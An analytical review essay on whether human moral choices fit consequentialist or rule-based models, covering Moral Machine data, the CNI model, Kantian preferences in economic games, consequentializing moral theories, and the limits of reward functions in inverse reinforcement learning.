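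The researchers calculated how much each attribute changed the probability of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors also favored women, athletes and executives, though less strongly. Their preference for letting the car stay on course was among the weakest.

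The visitors chose to take part, and those who filled in a survey were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the population, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for a small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Reweighting can correct for age, sex, income and education, but not for people's interest in taking part.

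The mix of dilemmas matters more for what we can conclude about ethical theories. In five of the six comparisons, both groups had the same number of characters, so in 10 of the 13 dilemmas counting them gives no reason to choose either group. In the two dilemmas about numbers, the larger group was the smaller one plus extra characters. A visitor might have to choose between killing a man and killing both a man and a woman. Anyone who thinks that another death makes things worse has a reason to kill only the man, without needing a theory about how to add up lives.

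### Twenty values and two rules

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used this dataset to compare models that they named after ethical theories. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), they took 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their "Utilitarian" model gives each group the value

v = Σ u_i l_i,

where l_i is the number of characters of type i in the group and u_i is a fitted value for that type. Their "Deontological" model ignores who the characters are and uses

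v = Σ λ_m f_m,

where f_m is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ_m is the fitted strength of that principle. It has two principles, which penalize a group if saving it requires a swerve and if its members are crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model adds the two sums together. In all three, the softmax rule turns the values into a probability of saving each group.

The researchers also trained a neural network, which can find complicated patterns without being told what to look for. They fitted everything on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest:

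| Model | Fitted numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |

People disagree about many of these dilemmas, so no model can reach 100%. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 80.4% by always predicting the answer that most participants had given to each dilemma. That estimate is probably too high, because it is tested on the same answers it was built from and so treats noise as predictable. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the unusual result to noise, but the ceiling estimate counts it as correctly predicted. The neural network may therefore be closer to the real limit than the figures suggest.

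To improve the Hybrid model, the researchers looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives an example in which a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. The model with two rules predicted that 41% of participants would save the woman, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between her and the cat. The network predicted 80%, and 78% actually saved her.

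The researchers responded by adding a principle that favors humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They added others for age, sex, fitness, status and number, and then many combinations of these. After four rounds, the expanded model matched the network's 76.8%.

The researchers called the added principles deontological, including the one that favors the larger group, though a consequentialist could reasonably claim that one. The additions also changed what the fitted values mean. In the final model, a man is worth 0.339 and a dog 0.333, because the separate principle about humans and animals now accounts for most of the difference between them. In another model fitted without that principle, a man is worth 0.692 and a dog 0.152. A reader would need to know what else was in each model to tell from these values how much participants valued a man's life relative to a dog's.

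### Are the successful models utilitarian?

The successful models use whatever values best fit the choices, rather than counting everyone equally. In the earlier paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which used a slightly smaller set of 12.5 million decisions, a model that gave every character the same value had an accuracy of 57.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Giving all humans one value and all animals another raised accuracy to 63.0%. Giving each of the 20 character types its own value raised it to 73.2%, and adding the two rules raised it to 76.3%.

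The website often put equal numbers on both sides, which made choices hard to predict with the equal-value models. The paper's formula also records only whether a type of character is present, not how many there are, which may have lowered these models' scores further. So their poor scores don't show that people ignore numbers. But the rise from 63.0% to 73.2% came entirely from distinctions among humans and among animals.

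Some of those distinctions have a utilitarian explanation, since children have more years ahead of them and doctors save other people. Visitors' preference for sparing executives over homeless people is harder to explain, as is their treatment of criminals. In a follow-up experiment, Agrawal and colleagues asked participants to choose between a dog and a person crossing legally in front of the car. About 88% saved a homeless man, but only 65% saved a criminal. A consequentialist could say that criminals do more harm, but a theory that needs a separate assumption for each result it doesn't predict is no longer simple.

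Other choices don't fit any model that just adds up a value for each person. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car is heading for a girl who is crossing illegally, and an old woman is in the other lane. 66% of participants saved the girl. When a woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side, though an additive model predicts no change because both sides gain the same value. When the girl's side was crossing legally, the extra women made almost no difference, with 89% saving the girl alone and 87% saving the pair. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants excuse a child for crossing illegally but blame an adult for it. If so, participants care about responsibility as well as about who dies.

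### How fair was the comparison with deontology?

Sütfeld and colleagues compared three ways of assigning values to obstacles, and Faulhaber and colleagues compared different switch points. Neither team fitted a model of a person who follows moral rules. Agrawal and colleagues did, but their "Deontological" model has two rules, neither of which depends on who is on the road. When there is no crossing signal, only the penalty for swerving applies, so the model makes the same prediction whether the car is heading for a cat or for five children. Deontologists, however, generally accept that people matter more than cats, and many accept that numbers matter when no constraint forbids saving the larger group.

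The difference between 71.9% and 63.0% therefore reflects how much information each model had. It is very weak evidence about whether people are utilitarians or deontologists.

The scenes also did little to distinguish the theories. The driver or the car only redirects a danger that already exists, which many deontologists permit. Nobody has to push a bystander into the road or use one person's body to protect others. To distinguish the theories, a study would need scenes in which saving more people requires breaking a rule that deontologists take seriously. The sidewalk trials come closest, but the rule against driving on a sidewalk is much weaker than the rule against murder.

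### What later studies add

The preference for saving more people has held up well. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, the 2025 review of simulator experiments, lists 13 applied studies, most of them about driving, and describes the results of most as utilitarian. The review uses that word loosely. For example, it applies the word to the experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, even though they wrote that choices between single obstacles have no clearly defined utilitarian answer.

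The main exception in the review is a simulator study in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Only 43% made the utilitarian choice to hit one pedestrian rather than five. Even when the alternative to hitting five was an empty lane, only 62.5% took it. Since no moral theory recommends hitting five people instead of nobody, many of the drivers who hit the five probably failed to see the empty lane or to reach it in time.

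Rates of self-sacrifice have varied much more. One study of 40 participants in the review found a rate of 82%, while another of 15 found no self-sacrifice. It would be a mistake to treat the switch point of four or five people as a stable fact about human values.

A refit of the Moral Machine data doesn't help choose between ethical theories. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate model to each of 137 countries, with 24 weights for moral features such as those in the original experiment. Each country's model picks the outcome with the higher weighted total. The paper uses these models to represent voters in a study of collective decisions, so it doesn't need to test whether people decide by adding up weights.

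*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simulator studies have repeatedly found a broadly consequentialist pattern. Its own experiments used ordinary traffic scenes with no lives at stake. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the traffic rules, and whether there was a collision, then asked professional ethicists and members of the public how acceptable the driving was. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect, while the effects of obeying the rules and avoiding a collision were less reliable. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because people may judge another driver's conduct differently from how they choose a lane. But lane-choice experiments don't vary the driver's character, so they can't show whether people care about it.

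People in these tasks clearly care a great deal about how many die, at least when everything else is equal, but they also care about rules. Adding the two rules to the 20 values raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gap between the "Utilitarian" model and the neural network. Adding the 20 values to the two rules raised it by 12.6 points. The larger gain doesn't show that people care more about who dies than about rules, because both gains depend on which dilemmas the website generated. Many of its scenes had no crossing signal, so a participant who cared deeply about the law had no chance to show it there.

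## What happens when experiments give rules and outcomes an equal chance?

When experimenters vary rules and outcomes separately, people respond to both. The driving studies were poorly suited to showing this because saving more people rarely meant breaking a serious rule. Other experiments, which use dilemmas, games for money and interviews, show it better.

### Why the standard dilemma is ambiguous

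In the footbridge case, pushing the stranger saves five people on the track but violates the norm against killing. Most sacrificial dilemmas similarly require a participant to break a norm by acting in order to get the better outcome. A participant who chooses to push may care a lot about the five, care little about the norm, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. A refusal is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from respect for the norm, indifference to the five, or a general reluctance to intervene.

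Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) wrote four versions of each dilemma for *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*. In two versions of the torture dilemma, a police officer could torture a suspect to find either kidnapped children or stolen paintings. In the other two, a colleague is already torturing the suspect for one of these reasons, and the officer could stop it. The norm against torture forbids the officer to start but requires the officer to stop the colleague. The design assumes that torture does more good than harm if it saves the children, and more harm than good if it only recovers the paintings.

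Their CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction, treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the participant picks the option with the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the participant picks the option that the norm favors.
3. If neither consideration has settled the answer, the participant does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

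The table applies the model to two imaginary participants. Ann has C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5. Bob has C = 0, N = 0.2 and I = 0.5.

| Should the officer... | Probability of acting | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| torture to save the children? | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 40% | 40% |
| torture to recover the paintings? | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 20% | 40% |
| stop torture that could recover the paintings? | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 80% | 60% |
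| stop torture that could save the children? | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) | 60% | 60% |

Ann and Bob look identical in the top row, which is the standard dilemma, even though Bob ignores outcomes completely. The other rows show the difference between them. C equals the value in the top row minus the value in the second. It also equals the value in the third row minus the value in the last, so the model predicts that outcomes make the same difference whether the norm forbids acting or requires it, which real answers could contradict.

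Across eight studies, Gawronski and colleagues found that participants generally responded to both consequences and norms. People with more psychopathic traits look like utilitarians in standard dilemmas because they are more willing to sacrifice one person, but in the CNI studies they cared less about norms rather than more about outcomes. Women are less willing than men to make the sacrifice, which the researchers attributed to a stronger response to norms and a stronger preference for inaction. A distracting memory task made participants more inclined to do nothing, but it didn't measurably change their response to outcomes or to norms. This result doesn't fit well with the popular theory that people need careful thought to reach outcome-based answers.

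### Objections to the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*, object that participants may not accept the researchers' view of which option has the better consequences or which one the norm favors. Some participants choose to act even when both the norm and the outcomes count against it. The model can only count such an answer as a preference for action, but the participant may have disagreed with the researchers about the scenario.

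In *Invariance Violations and the CNI Model of Moral Judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2023) gave participants the extra option of skipping a dilemma. This let them test the assumption that the parameters keep the same values across the different versions, and the assumption failed.

The relative sizes of C and N also don't show whether people care more about norms or outcomes, because they depend on which one the tree checks first. Suppose a fit gives C = 0.3 and N = 0.4. A tree that checks the norm first predicts exactly the same answers with C = 0.42 and N = 0.28, and no pattern of answers to the four versions can distinguish the two trees.

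I think the model's simplest and most secure result is that changing the norm changes people's answers, and so does changing the outcomes. That result doesn't depend on the tree.

### Kantian morality in games for money

People can respect a norm in a hypothetical dilemma without giving anything up. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people play 18 two-player games in which their choices could lose them money. The economists wanted to separate concern about who gets how much from what they call Kantian morality, which means judging a strategy by what you would earn if the other player used it too. The name refers to Kant's instruction to act only on principles you could will everyone to follow.

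In one of the games, a trust game, the first player can stop, which leaves both players with 30 points, or invest. If the first player invests, the second can split the proceeds equally or take 90 points and leave the investor 10. Each participant had an equal chance of being either player, said what they would do in both roles, and reported what they expected others to do.

The economists modeled a participant's utility as

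u = (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy,

where every quantity is an expected value. A positive α means that the participant dislikes having less than the other player, a positive β means that they dislike having more, and κ is the weight on Kantian morality.

Choices can reveal κ, as in the example of a participant who would split the proceeds but is sure that the other player would keep them. Her κ is 0.25 and her α is 0. She loses 20 points by investing when she moves first. That happens half the time, so her average loss is 10 points, which the model weights by 0.75 to get 7.5. If both players used her strategy, investing would raise her payoff from 30 points to whatever an equal split pays. When a split pays 70 each, the gain is 40, which the model weights by 0.25 to get 10, so she invests. When it pays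 50 each, the weighted gain is only 5, so she doesn't. If κ were 0, the size of the split wouldn't affect whether she invests, because she doesn't expect a split to happen.

The main estimates come from 112 participants. Van Leeuwen and Alger left out the other 24 because at least one of their estimates was implausibly large. They fitted models that assume one, two or three types of person:

| Model | Share of participants | α | β | κ |
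|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

People of every type put some weight on Kantian morality, usually about a tenth, and combine it with self-interest and a dislike of at least one kind of inequality. The types differ mainly in how people feel about having more than others.

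The estimate of κ depends on an assumption about risk. For the figures above, the economists assumed that participants don't mind risk, although 83% of participants chose cautiously in a separate lottery task. When the economists assumed instead that each extra point is worth less than the one before, the model fitted considerably better, and κ rose to between 0.17 and 0.24.

Kantian morality also added little to the predictions in the main analysis. The economists fitted each person's parameters on 17 games and predicted the remaining one. A model with only α and β was right 55.2% of the time, and adding κ raised this to 55.5%. A model of pure self-interest was right 48.8% of the time, and guessing would have been right about 21% of the time. Adding κ did improve the predictions noticeably in some of the versions that allowed for risk aversion. When van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the best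 model of each individual, with a penalty for extra parameters, they needed κ for only 21 of the 112 participants and β for 77. A small κ is hard to detect with 18 games per person, so this doesn't show that the other 91 had none. But the claim that everyone is slightly Kantian rests on pooled data and is much less secure than the claim that most people care about unequal payoffs.

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) raises a more basic objection. If payoffs are amounts of money, this kind of Kantian still ranks strategies by monetary outcomes, so the theory can't explain why people choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. I think that's right, but the outcomes in the κ term are hypothetical. A consequentialist who is sure that the other player will keep the money has no reason to care what would happen if that player split it.

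### What if everyone did that?

Psychologists have found the same kind of reasoning in moral judgments, where they call it universalization. Levine and colleagues (2020), in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, told participants about a lake where a new hook lets people catch more fish. The lake can support a few people using the hook, but the fish will die out if many do. Only one person starts using it. The researchers varied how many others would like to.

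Participants judged the person more harshly when many others were interested in the hook. A theory based only on actual outcomes can't explain the difference, because one person's hook does no damage in either case. A ready-made rule against the hook can't explain it either, because it would apply equally in both cases. Children showed a similar pattern.

So people have more options than adding up outcomes or following fixed rules. A person can use outcomes to work out a rule and then follow it even when breaking it would do no harm. A model with only those two options will put this person in the wrong group, and which group that is will depend on the cases.

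### Changing the chance that a choice takes effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, looked for a sign of non-consequentialist motives that doesn't depend on specifying which norm applies. Each participant received some money, decided how much to give to a charity, and sealed the decision in an envelope. A public random draw then determined whether the experimenters opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unread, in which case the charity got an amount fixed in advance.

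Suppose the experimenters open the envelope with probability p. For someone who cares only about outcomes, the expected value of giving d is

p × u(d) + (1 − p) × u₀,

where u(d) is the value of what happens if the gift of d goes ahead, and u₀ is the value of what happens after shredding. The participant can't affect u₀, so the d that makes u(d) largest is best for every p above zero. If giving $3 out of $10 is best when the gift will certainly go ahead, it's also best when the gift has a 1% chance. The costs and benefits both shrink to a hundredth of their former size, and the comparison between them stays the same.

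This holds for selfish people, altruists and people who hate inequality, even if they don't maximize expected utility. They only have to prefer one gamble to another whenever it gives them a better chance of an outcome they consider good enough, wherever they set that threshold.

A pure deontologist shouldn't respond to p either. Someone who believes they must give $3 will write down $3 whatever happens to the envelope. Only a person who mixes the two motives should change their decision. As p falls, the gift is less likely to happen, so giving costs less on average, but writing down a generous figure satisfies the sense of duty just as much. This person should usually become more generous as a result.

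Participants did become more generous. In the laboratory, 71 people gave an average of 25% when the envelope had a 15 in 16 chance of being opened, and 38% when the chance was 3 in 16. With so few people, the difference was significant only at the 10% level in a regression, but at the 5% level in a comparison of medians. In an online version with 902 people, gifts rose from 18% when they were certain to take effect to 27% when they had a 1% chance. However, the researchers could see every decision in the online version, including those they didn't carry out.

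Chen and Schonger checked some other explanations. One was that participants wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, counting what it would get after shredding. The experimenters sometimes gave the charity nothing after shredding and sometimes gave it the whole sum. In both cases, participants gave more when shredding became likely. People aiming for a fixed average should have given less in the second case, because the charity would probably get everything anyway. Participants might also have thought less carefully when their choice was unlikely to count, but they didn't spend less time deciding.

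I'm less convinced that the extra motive is duty. A participant might enjoy feeling generous, and can get that feeling cheaply by putting a gift in an envelope that will probably be shredded. The feeling is a consequence of the decision, and it comes whether or not the gift goes ahead. So the experiment is decent evidence that people value something about the act apart from what happens to the money, but it doesn't show that they are acting from duty in Kant's sense.

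The experiment also can't show what share of participants belonged to each type. Each participant saw only one probability, so we can't tell who would have changed their decision at a different one, and neither pure consequentialists nor pure deontologists would have changed theirs.

The result also makes the estimates of κ harder to interpret. Van Leeuwen and Alger paid participants for their actions in one randomly chosen game out of 18, so each decision had about a 6% chance of counting. If people act more morally when their choices probably won't matter, this payment method makes them look more moral than they would be with the full amount at stake.

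### Why people learn rules about acts

If people do care about acts as well as outcomes, they may have learned this from the examples they saw. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that a sensible learner will often infer a rule against doing something rather than a rule against letting it happen.

Suppose a child sees adults scold people for dropping litter. The rule might be "don't drop litter", or it might be "don't let litter lie around", which also forbids walking past someone else's litter. Suppose the narrow rule forbids 10 kinds of behavior, and the broad rule forbids those and 10 more. If the scoldings are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each scolding for dropping litter is twice as probable under the narrow rule. After five scoldings for dropping litter and none for walking past it, the evidence favors the narrow rule by 2⁵,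 or 32 to 1.

A good statistical learner, given ordinary examples, ends up with a rule about acts. It doesn't need an inborn respect for duty to learn this rule, because adults mostly correct children for what they do. This counts against the idea that fitting a theory to moral behavior naturally leads to consequentialism.

In their experiments, most participants inferred a rule about acts after seeing just one example of someone deliberately causing the bad result. That is faster than expected from the arithmetic alone, so people seem to start out expecting such rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, tested whether experience could change that expectation. They taught some participants three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome as well as causing it. These participants were then more likely than others to think a new rule also prohibited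 allowing an outcome. If everyday moral learning works like this, children raised in a community that often blamed people for what they allowed would think more like consequentialists.

### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked people directly for their reasons, which the models so far infer from choices. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney, and had each choose between two patients in three cases. The patients' profiles listed six features, including years of life they would gain, time spent waiting, and number of dependents.

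A standard model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Half of the participants treated some features in ways that don't fit this model. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others ignored differences they considered small, or counted dependents only if the children were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

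Participants also disagreed about why a feature mattered. Some wanted to know about smoking and drinking because these habits might damage the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings deserved lower priority. Consequentialists can readily accept the first reason, but the second is about what a patient deserves for past behavior. A modeler could rewrite the second as an outcome, but participants didn't describe it that way. A fitted model would represent both reasons as the same negative weight on smoking.

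Four of the 20 changed their minds about something during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgments. But many said that weighing features and adding them up came closest to their own method, though they couldn't give exact weights. Keswani and colleagues didn't test how well any model predicts these people's choices, and a weighted sum might predict them well. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong. Still, the interviews give good grounds for doubting that a weighted sum describes how they decide, even if it predicts what they choose.

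### A driving agent trained on human feedback

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to show utilitarianism failing to match people's preferences. They trained a simulated driving agent that was supposed to minimize casualties. When they rewarded it directly for doing so, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. When they trained it mainly on human judgments about which of two responses was more ethical, it chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test cases. They report that it chose self-sacrifice instead in about half of all scenarios, and conclude that it had learned ethics as people practice it.

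The evidence is far too thin for that. The human judgments came from two people, and the test set had 40 scenarios, so 42.5% is 17 correct answers. The 90.3% is the peak of a training curve, so it isn't directly comparable.

The agent's mistakes are also strange. Swerving left was the right answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but the agent trained on human feedback never did it, though it did swerve right. Admiration for self-sacrifice wouldn't explain why it avoided swerving left. This looks more like a training problem, and Mbrice and colleagues describe the learned reward as overfitting to noise in the human preferences. The experiment also isn't a fair test of deontology, because its "Kantian" agent only had to keep going straight in every scenario.

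### Does each person have a fixed mixture?

Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) gave the same participants several kinds of moral choice. Their six main tasks included a trolley dilemma with real stakes, four new games in which a better result required a questionable means, and a test of rule-following. Between 20% and 40% of choices were non-consequentialist, depending on the task.

The economists found no evidence of stable types. How someone chose in the trolley dilemma didn't predict how they chose in the other tasks, so the results don't suggest that a fifth or more of the population are deontologists. Van Leeuwen and Alger did find types, but their 18 games were all variations on three simple ones, so those types may not carry over to anything else.

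*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) suggests one reason people might switch. On their account, ethical theories are shortcuts that suit different problems when time and information are limited. Someone might count lives when there are only two options and the numbers are clear, but fall back on a rule when the effects are hard to trace. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. It would gain support if people reliably shifted toward rules when the consequences of an act were made harder to work out.

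The evidence therefore fits a mixture of considerations within each person better than a population divided into consequentialists and deontologists. Most people seem to care about outcomes and at least some norms, and many also care about inequality, what people deserve, or what would happen if everyone did the same. How much each consideration matters changes with the task, so a figure such as "70% consequentialist" would reflect the experimenter's choice of tasks as much as the participants.

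## Does a good consequentialist fit only reflect the kind of model that was tried?

A good consequentialist fit largely reflects the kind of model that was tried. Almost any pattern of moral choices fits some ranking of outcomes if the modeler can decide what counts as part of an outcome. A good fit is evidence for consequentialism only if the modeler restricted the ranking beforehand, for example to the number of deaths, and also tried other kinds of model.

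### Turning rules into rankings

Consequentializing a moral theory means finding a ranking of outcomes on which the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a method for doing this that the philosopher James Dreier published in 1993, which is to treat whatever features of an act matter to the theory as features of the outcome. If a theory treats breaking a promise as a reason against an act, an outcome that contains a broken promise ranks lower than it otherwise would. If the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, every outcome in which the agent breaks a promise ranks below every outcome in which the agent doesn't.

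The recipe needs a broad notion of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually include everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the fact that the agent performed it. The outcome of a lie then includes the fact that the agent lied. Utilitarians tend to count only what an act causes.

Dreier and Douglas Portmore hold that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. The encyclopedia describes a simple way to build one by ranking the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. Whenever this procedure works, it guarantees a match, so the match can't be evidence that people who follow the original theory care only about outcomes. Philosophers can similarly "Kantianize" utilitarianism by stipulating that an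 act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it produces the most pleasure, but nobody would conclude from this that utilitarians are really Kantians.

### Three cases

Suppose a participant called Maya gives three answers:

1. She would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one.
2. She would not push a man into the trolley's path to save five.
3. She would not kill an innocent person, even if that were the only way to stop two murderers who are each about to kill someone for an inheritance.

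A modeler looks for a ranking that fits all three. Each death adds 1 to an option's total, and Maya should choose the option with the lower total. The modeler can add a penalty of 5 for killing someone as a means, which applies to pushing the man, killing the innocent person and committing the two murders, but not to turning the trolley. In each cell of the table, the first number is the total for acting and the second is the total for refraining.

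| Ranking | Turn the trolley? | Push the man? | Kill one to stop two killings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 1 or 5: yes | 1 or 5: yes | 1 or 2: yes |
| Deaths, plus 5 for each killing as a means by anyone | 1 or 5: yes | 6 or 5: no | 6 or 12: yes |
| Deaths, plus 5 for each killing as a means by Maya | 1 or 5: yes | 6 or 5: no | 6 or 2: no |
| Maya's answers | yes | no | no |

Counting deaths gives the wrong answer about pushing the man. Adding a penalty for each killing, whoever commits it, corrects that, but it can't explain why Maya won't kill one person to prevent two killings. A larger penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of p, the total badness is 1 + p if she kills and 2 + 2p if she refrains, so killing always comes out better.

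The ranking that works is agent-relative, meaning it differs from person to person. Each person's ranking, like Maya's, penalizes the killings that person commits. The encyclopedia gives a rationale for such rankings with the example of Abe, who could break a promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he, unlike a bystander, has a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the others break theirs.

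An absolute constraint against killing as a means also fits all three answers, if Maya minimizes deaths whenever the constraint allows it. The personal penalty and the absolute constraint disagree only when enough people are on the track. Under the personal penalty, pushing is as bad as six deaths, so the two options tie with six people on the track. With seven or more, the personal penalty implies that Maya should push, but the absolute constraint still forbids it. More answers to the standard footbridge case, which has five people on the track, would not show which description is right.

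In smaller cases, how often people refuse could help distinguish the personal penalty from a constraint. Under the softmax rule, if each death has a weight of 1, the penalty predicts that Maya will refuse to push 98% of the time with two people on the track but only 73% of the time with five. A constraint with a fixed rate of mistakes predicts no change. But someone with an absolute constraint might also waver more as the number of deaths rises, so this test depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

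### Is an agent-relative ranking still consequentialist?

Brown argues that some moral theories can't be recast as consequentialist ones. Consequentialists tell everyone to maximize the same thing, the good, and he takes this to require a single ranking of possible worlds for everyone. Suppose that in one world Maya commits a murder and Leo doesn't, and in another Leo commits one and Maya doesn't. Under a constraint against murder, Maya must choose the world in which Leo is the murderer, and Leo must choose the world in which Maya is. A consequentialist theory can't require both choices, because a single ranking can't put each world above the other.

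A consequentializer could reply that Maya and Leo do have the same aim, just as two runners both aim to win the race. The ranking could then cover pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone. Brown answers that such a ranking would also have to compare a world from Maya's position with a world from Leo's, and these comparisons never affect what anyone should choose. Many rankings would therefore give the same verdicts, and none of them would be *the* good. His argument assumes that Maya and Leo could face the same pair of worlds. He acknowledges that if we considered only choices people could really face, different agents might never share any options, and his neutrality condition would then rule nothing out.

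Philosophers still disagree about how to define consequentialism. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, defines it as ranking options from a neutral perspective, which excludes Maya's penalty. Dreier and Portmore allow agent-relative rankings. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends an agent-neutral consequentialism that includes constraints by assessing states of affairs from a first-person standpoint. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral too. The choice of definition doesn't affect how well the personal penalty predicts Maya's choices, so two researchers could agree on the best model of her behavior and disagree about whether she is a consequentialist.

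Even agent-relative rankings cannot represent some patterns of choice. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take either the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small piece, the guest must take the small one. No ranking of the pieces fits both cases, because the first requires the medium and small pieces to tie and the second requires the small piece to rank higher.

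The modeler could keep the ranking by treating "the medium piece when a bigger one is available" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" as different outcomes. Dietrich and List show that this always works if each option includes a full description of the choice it belongs to. But then the ranking just lists the verdicts. For the claim that people rank outcomes to be testable, the modeler has to decide what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices.

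Even that may concede too much to consequentializers. Hurley argues that they can't reproduce Kantian ethics or Aristotelian virtue ethics without either leaving out features that affect the verdicts or giving up a substantive form of consequentialism.

### What a reward function can express

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) raises the same problem, because it assumes that people maximize something. Card and Smith express rule consequentialism as choosing the policy with the highest expected total of discounted value. They note that, with a finite set of states and acts, this is equivalent to the standard framework of reinforcement learning. IRL uses that framework and infers only the rewards.

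Some reward function will nearly always fit the observed behavior. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any policy that prescribes one act in each state becomes optimal if the reward is +1 for the prescribed act and −1 for anything else. Someone who never lies then gets +1 for each true statement. This reward function reproduces the behavior perfectly, but it only restates the rule against lying.

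When the best reward function fits badly, a softmax model treats the remaining mismatch as noise. A very poor fit might make the modeler suspicious, but the method can only return a reward function, so it can't show that the person isn't maximizing anything. To find that out, the modeler has to compare the softmax model with a different kind of model, such as one that infers norms.

Reward functions are also limited in what they can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the act and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They proved that for some combinations of an environment and a set of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one. Their simplest example is a grid in which the task is to always move in the same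 direction. Always going left is acceptable and so is always going up, but mixing the two isn't.

A smaller case shows why this is impossible. Suppose an official decides two applications in turn and cares only about treating the applicants alike. Let g₁ and r₁ be the rewards for granting and refusing the first application, and g₂ and r₂ the rewards for the second. Equal treatment earns g₁ + g₂ or r₁ + r₂, and unequal treatment earns g₁ + r₂ or r₁ + g₂. The two totals for equal treatment have the same sum as the two for unequal treatment, so the equal treatments can't both earn more than both unequal ones. Discounting the second decision doesn't help, because it shrinks g₂ and r₂ by the same proportion.

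An IRL system that watched this official grant both applications could still infer that granting applications is rewarding, and it would predict every decision correctly. The mistake would show up only if someone forced the official to refuse the first application. The official would then refuse the second as well, but the inferred reward would predict a grant.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share of sets that Markov rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

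Adding history to the state can help, as it did for the care robot that had to remember consent. If the state records the first decision, a reward for matching that decision solves the official's problem. A modeler could even include the whole past, but Kasenberg and colleagues object that the learner would then never be in the same state twice. It would have no repeated experience to learn from.

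A later paper, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), gives five conditions that are necessary and sufficient, under its assumptions, for rewards to express a set of preferences. Abel and Ho explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility theory and the fifth concerns timing. One of the four rules out treating anything as infinitely worse than anything else. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward functions can't represent goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Such goals include an absolute constraint that no number of lives can outweigh, but not a finite penalty, such as one equivalent to five deaths.

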